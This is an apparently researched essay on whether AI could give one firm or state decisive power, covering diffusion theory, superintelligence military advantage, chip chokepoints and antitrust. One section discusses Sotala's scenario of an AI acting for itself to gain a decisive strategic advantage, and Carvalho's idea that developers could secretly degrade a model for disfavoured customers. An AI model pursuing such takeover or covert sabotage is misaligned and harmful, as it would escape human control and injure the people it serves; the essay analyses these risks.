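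Ding argues that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy faster than other countries do, even if someone else invented it. His main opponents think a country rises by dominating the most important new industry of its time, such as cotton in the 18th century or chemicals in the late 19th. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews, goes through his cases.

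In the First Industrial Revolution, British trade associations supported a large class of mechanical engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs, which helped machinery spread. Later, Germany had the leading chemists, but the United States spread machine tools and basic chemical processes across many industries and overtook Britain. Japan is the most useful case because the two theories predict different results. Japan didn't overtake the United States, as it should have if leading a new industry were enough, since Japanese firms led the world in consumer electronics in the 1980s. Ding attributes this to computers spreading more widely through the American economy.

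On this view, engineers who can install ordinary systems in ordinary firms matter more than a few famous laboratories. Ding thought the United States was better placed than China to train and spread such engineers, although China was publishing and patenting a great deal.

Daniel Drezner, one of the reviewers, finds the history persuasive but the theory hard to use in advance, because nobody can be sure which new technologies will be general-purpose. If the benefits take decades to arrive, a change of leading power may be under way long before any government notices. He also complains that the book leaves out politics, even though faster adoption creates losers who may resist it. In the same collection, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether dependence on foreign suppliers could hold back a country that is otherwise good at adopting technology. They point out that the countries best at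 spreading technology have not all become dominant.

Ding's theory supports the idea that great power can come from many modest uses of a technology rather than a single decisive machine. It gives much less support to the idea that one actor could own all those uses. The gains in his cases came from thousands of separate firms, and a government that restricted the technology to a few owners would have slowed the spread that made the country rich. The theory also explains how a country becomes the leading economy, which is far short of economic dominance. Britain, for example, produced less than a tenth of world output in 1900.

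Timing is a further difficulty. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, finds that steam, electricity and computing all had big effects on productivity, but after a long delay for steam and electricity. An IMF article (2025) reports his explanation that steam's gains came only after 1830 because the industries using it were at first too small to raise the whole economy's growth much. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, similarly concludes from the history of electricity and the digital computer that general-purpose technologies tend to transform economies, armies and politics very gradually, with some sectors changing long before others.

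Slow adoption gives rivals time to copy the technology, but it can also protect a leader whose rivals adopt it even more slowly. Ding's cases show that a country can stay ahead in using a technology long after everyone knows how it works.

A collection of narrow systems also may not have the lasting effects of a general-purpose technology. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) distinguish general-purpose technologies from inventions like the light bulb, which raise productivity as people adopt them but stop adding to growth once everyone has one. A narrow system such as an invoice reader looks much more like a light bulb. Machine learning as a whole may lead to new products for decades, but a firm that owns three hundred finished applications doesn't own the inventions that will replace them.

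Garfinkel thinks that if AI eventually replaces human labour in most fields, the closest comparisons are the Industrial Revolution and the beginning of farming, which were much larger changes than electricity. Neither gave one state control of the world, though both gave some societies enough power to conquer others.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, argues that general-purpose advances and long-run economic shifts have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons. Its examples include the marine chronometer, steamships and quinine. The chronometer, a clock that let merchant ships work out their longitude, also let navies reach countries that had been safe from them. Steamships and quinine, a treatment for malaria, extended the reach of European armies. None of these was a weapon, but together with guns they helped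 a few states rule much of the world. The conquered societies had little chance to copy the technology in time, whereas the firms and countries competing in AI today are usually months apart.

### The case for a nuclear-scale advantage

Hendrycks and colleagues think comparisons with electricity miss the most dangerous consequences of AI. They are concerned with superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at almost all mental work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the military case in detail in *Situational Awareness* (2024).

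Aschenbrenner first argues that superintelligence would provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, each better than the best human, who would work on weapons as well as everything else. He imagines a century of military progress in less than ten years. A country one to three years ahead would then have an advantage like the one the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991.

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and months to dig in. The coalition, which Aschenbrenner puts 20 to 30 years ahead in technology, destroyed that army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition's advantage came from combining many technologies, including guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked through dust. A large enough lead in ordinary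 military engineering can therefore be decisive without any single revolutionary weapon.

The argument becomes much stronger if superintelligence can also overcome nuclear deterrence. Nuclear-armed countries are hard to conquer because some of their weapons would survive a first strike, especially those on submarines. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors to find the submarines, swarms of tiny drones to sabotage other launchers, and automated factories to build thousands of interceptors for every missile that remains. Hendrycks and colleagues call this position a "strategic monopoly", because the leader could decide the fate of every rival. They distinguish this from "subnuclear dominance", in which the leader has overwhelming cyberweapons or drones but must still fear nuclear retaliation.

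An actor with a superintelligence would be in a stronger position than the United States was in 1945. The atomic bomb added one new weapon to an otherwise familiar war, while a superintelligence could improve the weapons, the factories that make them and the means of delivery. Truman was limited partly by the small number of bombs and by unreliable delivery, and an actor with a superintelligence might overcome both weaknesses within a few years.

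Pruet and colleagues describe a less extreme version of the same worry. If AI made undersea sensing progress ten times faster from 2030, the field would make a century's worth of advances by 2040. The United States plans to rely for decades on twelve new missile submarines. Before the last one enters service, the technology for finding them could be far beyond anything their designers planned for. This would require only a large speed-up in one field, not a superintelligence that takes over every field.

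A century of progress in ten years means research moves ten times faster than usual. A two-year lead would then equal 20 years of ordinary progress, which is consistent with the comparison to Iraq. But seven months, the average gap between American and Chinese models in Epoch AI's data, would equal less than six years. For a seven-month lead to equal 20 years, research would have to move 34 times faster than usual. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months might be enough if AI improves extremely rapidly, but he also argued that security at American companies was so weak that China could steal their work.

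Iraq in 1991 was also an easier opponent than a nuclear power would be. It couldn't strike American cities or call on a strong ally. The coalition aimed only to free Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years. Controlling another country also involves occupying and governing it, which may be harder than winning a battle.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that any country could reach a strategic monopoly without interference. If a government tried to build superintelligence in a large desert compound, satellites could easily spot the site and missiles could hit it. Rivals who feared for their survival would have strong reason to sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the leading AI powers are already in it.

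### Could narrow systems do the same?

Nearly every step of this argument depends on a general system. An automated scientist has to choose problems, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and move to another field when the first one stalls. Three hundred tools that each do one task can speed up parts of this work, but people would still have to do the rest. Rapidly multiplying robot factories also require machines that can do all the work of building more factories, so many separate automations wouldn't necessarily make them possible.

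Part of the argument also applies to narrow systems, because modern armies combine sensors, communications, vehicles and weapons, and a country could improve each with a different program. Horowitz describes layers of narrow systems that together help manage a complex operation. He also suggests that large swarms of cheap robots could threaten the small numbers of expensive aircraft and ships on which rich countries rely. The Gulf War gives some support to the idea that many separate improvements can add up, since the coalition won with a broad set of better equipment.

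But besides a rich economy and good business software, such an army would need military data, people who had trained with the systems, and commanders willing to reorganise their forces around them. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior American security officials and often heard that adoption would be the deciding factor. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared an organisation that can't absorb AI to someone with a wired jaw at a feast. Cheap swarms might also reduce the richest country's lead, because poorer countries could afford them too.

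A few narrow systems could be decisive if they worked on the right problem. For example, if a program for interpreting underwater sensors and a fleet of sensor drones made every missile submarine visible, they would directly threaten nuclear deterrence. But this would be a concentrated strategic technology of the old kind, valuable for what it could do to one military target, and the manufacturer's furnace controls would contribute nothing to it.

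The many-systems route is harder to sabotage. A rival can attack one large research project, or the few data centres that train its model, but it would have to attack a whole economy to disable enough of three hundred applications spread through factories and offices to matter. A rival is therefore less likely to stop gradual accumulation by force, although it can still copy the systems, raise tariffs or build up its own industry.

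### Chips and fissile material

AI needs physical inputs as well as software, which makes it less different from nuclear weapons than software alone would be. Hendrycks and colleagues compare advanced AI chips with uranium, which governments could control to limit who built a bomb. They think governments should similarly know where the best chips are, track their sale and stop smuggling. This is possible in principle because chips are physical objects with serial numbers. Pruet and colleagues roughly estimate that the United States has more than five million AI chips.

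The machines that make the chips are even easier to count. In 2024 ASML sold 44 of its most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Each costs well over $100 million and fills a room. Lithography machines resemble uranium enrichment plants in that controlling a small number of sites affects everything produced later.

Hendrycks and colleagues also expect chips to become a measure of economic power, because AI agents running on them could do the work of skilled employees. The same scarce chips would then raise output and support an army, whereas the nuclear comparison normally separates economic power from military power.

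Unlike plutonium, chips have no critical mass. Six kilograms of plutonium can make a bomb and a few grams can't, but a country with half as many chips as another can still run half as many programs. Chips also become outdated within a few years, while plutonium stays usable for decades, so a country that seized most of the world's chips today would have to keep control of the factories to stay ahead.

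Civilian and military uses are also harder to separate for AI than for nuclear technology. Most nuclear power stations use uranium enriched to 3–5%, while weapons normally need about 90%, so inspectors can measure a sample and learn something about its owner's intentions. The same AI chip can run software for planning deliveries or simulating missiles without any physical change.

The supply of AI chips may also be less restricted than it looks. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that China could build good AI chips without the most advanced lithography, though at a higher cost. He expected electric power to limit the largest training projects more than chips would, and China had recently added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States had in total. If he is right, an owner of the best lithography machines could make AI more expensive for its rivals but couldn't stop them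 from building it.

Control over chips would matter most for training the leading general-purpose models and running them for millions of users. It would do little to protect the owner of many narrow systems because, as Horowitz notes, running a trained program takes far less computing power than training it. If the world had ten million AI chips and a bloc held 95% of them, everyone else would still have half a million. One chip can run many invoice readers, so half a million would be enough for every firm in the excluded countries to automate its invoices.

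## From economic share to power over others

Power here means the ability to make others do what they would otherwise refuse to do. In 1995 Japan produced almost 18% of world output at market exchange rates, but it relied on the United States for its defence and had little ability to coerce other large countries. North Korea produces a tiny fraction of that, yet its nuclear weapons make other governments very reluctant to attack it.

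### How wealth becomes control

The simplest way to turn money into control is to buy things, and a buyer doesn't have to pay for everything it controls. Someone who owns 51% of a company that owns 51% of a second company can usually decide what the second one does, after paying for only about 26% of it. With a third company in the chain, the figure falls to 13%. But a purchase needs a willing seller and a government that allows it. In January 2025 President Biden blocked Japan's Nippon Steel from buying US Steel. The deal went through five months later, after the American government got a "golden share" that lets it veto some of US Steel's decisions.

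Lobbying is cheap by comparison. Companies and other groups spent about $4.4 billion lobbying the American federal government in 2024, and a firm with 1% of world output could match that with about a third of 1% of its income. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho expects AI companies to spend on political donations, patronage and persuasion as well. Such spending probably works best on questions that few voters follow, such as the wording of a tax exemption. It should work less well for a firm taking over one industry after another, because every threatened company has a reason to lobby against it.

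A supplier can also gain power over a government that depends on it. In 2022, Ukraine's army relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, refused a request that year to extend coverage for an attack on the Russian fleet in Crimea. SpaceX's 2022 sales were less than 0.01% of world output. Musk could refuse because Ukraine had no substitute for Starlink and no legal authority over an American company. The American government would have been much better able to insist.

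The most direct way to turn wealth into power over others is to pay for armed force. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put world military spending at $2.7 trillion in 2024, of which the United States spent about $1 trillion. A firm with 1% of world output, or about $1.26 trillion a year, could pay for a serious army if it cut most other spending. It would also need bases on somebody's territory, weapons suppliers, and soldiers or machines that would obey it against a government. In June 2023 the Wagner Group, a Russian private army, rebelled and marched towards Moscow. It gave up within a day, and its leader died in a plane crash two months later.

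The remaining route is to withhold something essential. To do this, an actor must control a chokepoint, which is an input that others need and very few suppliers can provide. The actor must also be able to bear the loss of sales.

### Power from a chokepoint

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why an actor may not need a large share of world output to coerce others. Networks that carry money, goods and information tend to develop hubs, which have far more connections than other points. A government with authority over a hub can collect information that passes through it or cut others off from it. Farrell and Newman call these the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the resulting power as a bargaining advantage that comes from an actor's position in a network.

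To gain power over others through a network hub, a government needs legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can make it cooperate. The United States and its allies have both for the messaging system that banks use to arrange transfers, so as long as they agree with one another, they can spy on payments and shut countries out. On the internet, the United States could make companies hand over information but had no institutions for disconnecting other countries. Farrell and Newman use this difference to show that such power doesn't simply follow from market size or military strength.

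A firm that owns a hub may have little of this power itself. SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that runs the main messaging system for banks, disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 to comply with European Union sanctions.

China's controls on rare earths are a good test of what a chokepoint can achieve. Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use in magnets, electronics and weapons. The raw materials sell for several billion dollars a year, or less than 0.01% of world output. In 2024 China mined 60% of the rare earths used in magnets and refined 91% of them, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026).

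In April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs on most of the world, China began to require export licences for seven rare-earth metals and for magnets made from them. Its rare-earth exports to the United States fell by about a quarter, year on year, through September, according to Caixin Global (2025). On 9 October China announced much broader rules. Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025) reports that even a foreign company exporting from a third country would need a Chinese licence if its product contained more than 0.1% Chinese material. China would grant no licences for military users.

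Trump responded by threatening a 100% tariff and a ban on exports of critical software, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). Three weeks later he met Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, and the two agreed to a truce. China suspended the October rules for a year and promised to buy American soybeans.

In return, China won some real concessions. The United States delayed for a year a rule that extended its export restrictions to any company at least half owned by a firm on its restricted list. It also halved a 20% tariff imposed over fentanyl, as Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* (2025) explains. The Northern Miner's *China to suspend new REE export controls for 1 year* reports that American tariffs on Chinese goods fell from 57% to 47%, which reflects that cut. Trump also dropped the 100% tariff, but he had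 threatened it only because of the October rules. China still faced high tariffs, and Trump said it would not get the newest American AI chips.

Some analysts thought the truce favoured China, according to Down To Earth. The two sides gave different impressions of what had happened to the April controls. The White House claimed that general licences would effectively remove them, according to Fortune (2025), while Antena 3 says they remained in force.

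The truce was still temporary a year later, in November 2026, when China extended its pause on the October rules by only two months. American officials complained that China hadn't fully kept its promises on rare earths, and the United States then announced plans for a new 20% tariff on Chinese goods, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). So China, with about a sixth of world output, used a tiny industry to make a larger economy change its policy. But it won delays and lower tariffs, which is far from control over American decisions, and the United States could threaten China with chokepoints of its own.

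Using a chokepoint also gives customers a reason to replace it. Farrell and Newman cite an opposing view from Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who argued that networks have several possible hubs and that imbalances between countries tend to shrink as gaps fill. But replacement can take years. After China restricted rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, Japan cut the Chinese share of its imports from about 90% to about 60% over roughly a decade. China first restricted gallium, a metal used in some chips, in August 2023. More than two years later, no Western project was likely to reach a useful scale within 12 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025).

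### Could a narrow system be a chokepoint?

The harm from losing an input is roughly the monthly loss times the number of months until a substitute arrives. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 cars a day at a profit of $3,000 each. If production stops for lack of a magnet that costs a few dollars, the factory loses about $90 million a month, or more than $2 billion if a new source takes two years. If a supplier withdraws an invoice reader that saves a customer $100,000 a year, and a replacement takes two months, the customer loses less than $17,000, and its clerks can read the invoices in the meantime. The magnet supplier can therefore threaten a loss more than 100,000 times as large as the invoice reader's supplier can.

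Some narrow software is much harder to replace. Engineers can't design an advanced chip without specialised programs, and three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, supply most of them. These programs contain decades of work and depend on close cooperation with chip factories. In May 2025 the American government told the three companies to stop selling to China without a licence. It lifted the restriction in early July, as part of a deal in which China agreed to speed up approvals of rare-earth exports. This is probably the best evidence that a narrow system can be a chokepoint, but the American government, rather than the companies, used it as one.

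An ordinary system could also become hard to remove if a customer connects it to hundreds of other programs. The slow integration that delays the gains from automation would then protect the supplier, because switching would mean repeating it. A single-purpose program can do widespread damage. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers and grounded thousands of flights. But most of its customers recovered within days, and a supplier that caused such a failure on purpose could probably do it only once before customers removed its software and prosecutors pursued its managers.

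Information may be a more promising source of power for the owner of many narrow systems. If a million firms used one company's invoice reader, and contracts and privacy laws let that company combine the records, it could learn who was buying what, at what price, and who was paying late. This information could help the company choose which competitors to buy, or help a government with authority over it find people evading sanctions.

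If all these applications run on one general-purpose model, whoever controls that model can disrupt them all. Carvalho imagines that its developers could start the equivalent of a national strike by refusing service to a country. They could also secretly make the model work worse for a firm they disfavoured, and the firm would find this hard to prove. But the threat is weak wherever an open-weight model would do the job, as it would for invoices and deliveries. Carvalho accepts that cheap, widely available models would remove this power.

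### What governments do to dominant firms

A firm rich enough to threaten a government is also worth seizing. Paul Christiano expected such seizures to be more common than dominant firms successfully taking what belonged to others. He explained in Katja Grace's reading group that AI looked better suited to production than to war, which also takes large investments in people and equipment. He thought a sophisticated AI might do well in an all-out conflict against an unprepared world, but he would have been surprised if the world were still unprepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible.

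The English East India Company is the strongest counterexample. It began as a trading company in 1600 and, after several military victories, gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces in 1765. By 1803 it had about 260,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army. The company used income from trade to pay for military force, which it then used to gain more revenue. Christiano thought this was unlikely.

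But the company had a royal charter that let it wage war, and it operated thousands of miles from the government that could revoke that charter. Parliament began to supervise the company in 1773, when the company needed a loan to avoid bankruptcy. It ended the company's monopoly on most Indian trade in 1813, stopped it from trading at all in 1833, and gave its territories and army to the Crown in 1858, after a major rebellion. That was too late to help the people the company had ruled for almost a century.

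Standard Oil refined about 90% of American oil around 1880. Competitors had reduced its share to about two-thirds by 1911, when the Supreme Court ended its control of the industry by breaking it into 34 companies. The court confiscated nothing from the shareholders, who received stock in the new companies. John D. Rockefeller, the founder, became even richer as the price of that stock rose.

The American government's treatment of AT&T, the national telephone company, is more relevant to an actor that wants to lead many industries. In a 1956 settlement, AT&T agreed to license its existing patents to other American firms, mostly without charge, which made its technology easier to copy. It also agreed to stay out of most businesses other than regulated communications, which stopped it from using its strength in one trade to enter others. The government sued again in 1974, and AT&T gave up its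 local telephone companies in 1984.

China's government has acted much faster. In October 2020 Jack Ma, founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later they halted the stock-market launch of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled, which was about to raise roughly $35 billion. In 2021 the authorities fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, and banned companies that tutored children in school subjects from making a profit. Ma gave up control of Ant in 2023. Chinese technology firms' vast amounts of data and hundreds of millions of customers gave them no way to resist.

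The latest American case took longer and ended in a milder remedy. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolised two markets in online advertising. PPC Land (2026) reports that on 2 September 2026 she let Google keep both its advertising exchange and its software for publishers, but imposed rules on how its auctions work. She also rejected a proposal to make part of the auction software public, so competitors won't be able to copy it that way. The ruling came more than three and a half years after the government brought the case in January 2023. If a dominant firm's capital doubled every year, as Tom Davidson thought possible after AGI, it would have grown about twelvefold in that time.

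These cases support a weaker version of Christiano's claim. Outright confiscation was rare, but each government prevailed once it decided to act. However, only the East India Company had an army, and none of the firms had anything close to 1% of today's world output, let alone half. Their defeats are weak evidence about what would happen to a firm that supplied its government's weapons or most of its tax revenue.

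A company's property consists of legal rights, and a government decides whether to enforce them. The government can tax the company, split it, replace its managers or cancel its licences, and use police to enforce these decisions. No higher authority can do this to a country. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's foreign reserves, but they couldn't dissolve Russia, and its army went on fighting in Ukraine. Other countries can limit a dominant state only through trade restrictions, alliances and war. Each of these is a burden on the countries that use it, and several countries usually have to act together.

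The distinction becomes less clear if the firm and the government work together. Carvalho expects the American government to fund the leading AI companies, protect them from spies and exempt them from regulations because it wants to stay ahead of China. It would then have less reason to weaken them. But such a partnership creates risks for the company too, and Chatham House cites the recent dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic as an example.

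### Gaining an advantage without most of the world's output

Money and law might matter less if an actor had some capability that nobody could defend against. Most early writing on AI takeover assumed that such a capability would require a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap to superhuman ability in everything. In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, Kaj Sotala argues that a hard takeoff would be enough but isn't necessary, and that the better question is which abilities an AI needs and how good it has to be at each.

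If attacking is easier than defending in some field, such as biological warfare, a fairly small lead in that field might be enough, because defenders must stop every attack. Sotala lists several things that increase the lead an attacker needs. An AI that cares about living people can't use the most destructive methods. An AI that depends on human-run power stations can't destroy the society that runs them unless it can rebuild what it needs. Attacks that spread indiscriminately are also less useful than ones that harm only an opponent.

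Sotala's attacker is an AI acting for itself, but the reasoning also applies to a government or a group of people. It supports the view that an actor doesn't need half of world output to do enormous harm, but it gives little support to the many-systems argument, because a single weapon would be decisive, as a program for finding submarines would be. Ordinary automation might matter afterwards. Vadim Kosoy, commenting on the article, pointed out that as people automate more infrastructure, an AI could more easily survive without them and would also have more targets to attack.

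Alexei Turchin, who writes about global catastrophic risks, came closer to the many-systems argument in 2018. He proposed that a nuclear power's intelligence service might gain a decisive advantage by combining several kinds of narrow AI, mainly to gather and analyse information about its rivals. Such a service already has secret data, a large budget and the backing of a state's armed forces, and it could use published research while keeping its own results secret. Turchin thought it might then use its advantage to watch for dangerous AI projects worldwide and stop anyone from building superintelligence. He called this the logical plan for a hypothetical rational agent and said he wasn't recommending it.

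The proposal has serious weaknesses, some of which Turchin describes himself. He expected any such advantage to last at most a year. A government might not know it was ahead, because its rivals hide their abilities, and it could start a world war if it overestimated its lead. A corrupt or oppressive government might also use worldwide surveillance mainly to protect itself. Knowing more about a nuclear-armed rival doesn't stop the rival from retaliating, and the United States found it hard to make other countries obey even when it alone had atomic weapons.

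Turchin's assumption about who leads in AI also looks weaker now. Intelligence services were once decades ahead of universities in some areas of cryptography, but private companies build today's leading AI models, and governments are among their customers. A service might still have better data and fewer legal limits than anyone else, which could give it an important advantage in espionage, though that falls far short of controlling the world.

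### Does automation weaken the check?

To restrain a firm, a government must be willing as well as able. 80,000 Hours argues that automation could make governments less willing to act for ordinary people. Governments now have a financial reason to keep their citizens healthy and educated, because citizens work and pay taxes. That reason would disappear if AI companies provided most of the government's revenue. Strikes would also lose their force if machines did the work, and an uprising would be less likely to succeed against automated soldiers.

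Carvalho describes how the change might happen. As people lose their jobs, income tax revenue falls just when more of them need support. The government then has to raise more money from companies and capital, and the AI companies can bargain over how it spends their taxes. Taxing them may also become harder. Today a family that owns a car factory sells cars and uses the profits to buy food and pay a gardener, and the state taxes several of these transactions. If the factory instead made robots that grew the family's food and tended its garden, there would be no sales or wages to tax.

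Countries with large oil revenues offer a rough comparison, since their governments also depend on an industry that employs few people. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic, though Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011 after studying much longer periods. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. A government's source of income probably affects how it treats its citizens, but institutions already in place can limit the effect.

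The argument is weaker for narrow systems, because people still do the bottleneck tasks. Those people may gain leverage. In January 2019, during a US government shutdown, about ten air traffic controllers stayed away from work at two centres. Flights into New York's LaGuardia airport stopped for a time, and the shutdown ended the same day. But people in jobs that machines can do would lose leverage, and the few essential workers might not use theirs to help everyone else.

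A government that wanted to resist a supplier might also be unable to. If it had dismissed the staff who used to assess benefits or manage military supplies, it might have nobody to do this work when the supplier withdrew its software. It could reduce this danger by keeping trained staff, owning its records and buying from more than one company. These precautions cost money every year and may seem wasteful while nothing has gone wrong.

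Carvalho's main economic remedy is competition policy. He wants governments to limit the accumulation of economic control, whereas American courts have for decades mostly asked whether a firm's conduct harms consumers, for example by raising prices. That test could miss the many-systems argument's imaginary manufacturer, which lowers its prices whenever it enters a new trade. Its share of each market might also be too small to raise concern. The American merger guidelines of 2023 treat a combined market share above 30% as one sign that a merger may be harmful. A firm with 25% of every market would be below that threshold everywhere while controlling a quarter of the economy.

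One reply is that such a policy may have little to prevent. Carvalho describes his own scenario as an unlikely worst case. He thinks the January 2025 release of DeepSeek-R1, a capable Chinese model that anyone could download, made it less likely that a few developers would monopolise AI. 80,000 Hours adds that existing laws might be enough, because voters, companies and officials who have power today will try hard to keep it. But Carvalho thinks cheap models would reduce the danger without removing it. The profits might go instead to companies that sell applications, and a successful one could grow very quickly if it didn't have to hire many people.

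Limiting a firm that has grown by being efficient also has drawbacks. Its customers may pay higher prices, and rules based on size could discourage useful investment. Carvalho notes that governments may want to restrict competition in AI because competition cuts the profits that pay for research and pushes developers to take risks with safety. A government strong enough to control the largest companies could also abuse its power. 80,000 Hours warns that stricter oversight of AI companies might make it easier for government officials to seize power themselves.

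Competition policy can't do much about a dominant country, since breaking up an American company leaves its parts in the United States. Carvalho therefore also wants other rich countries to develop their own AI systems. Chatham House finds that many governments are already looking for alternatives to foreign suppliers, even when these cost more or work less well. It thinks this could make it harder for one or two countries to dominate the industry.
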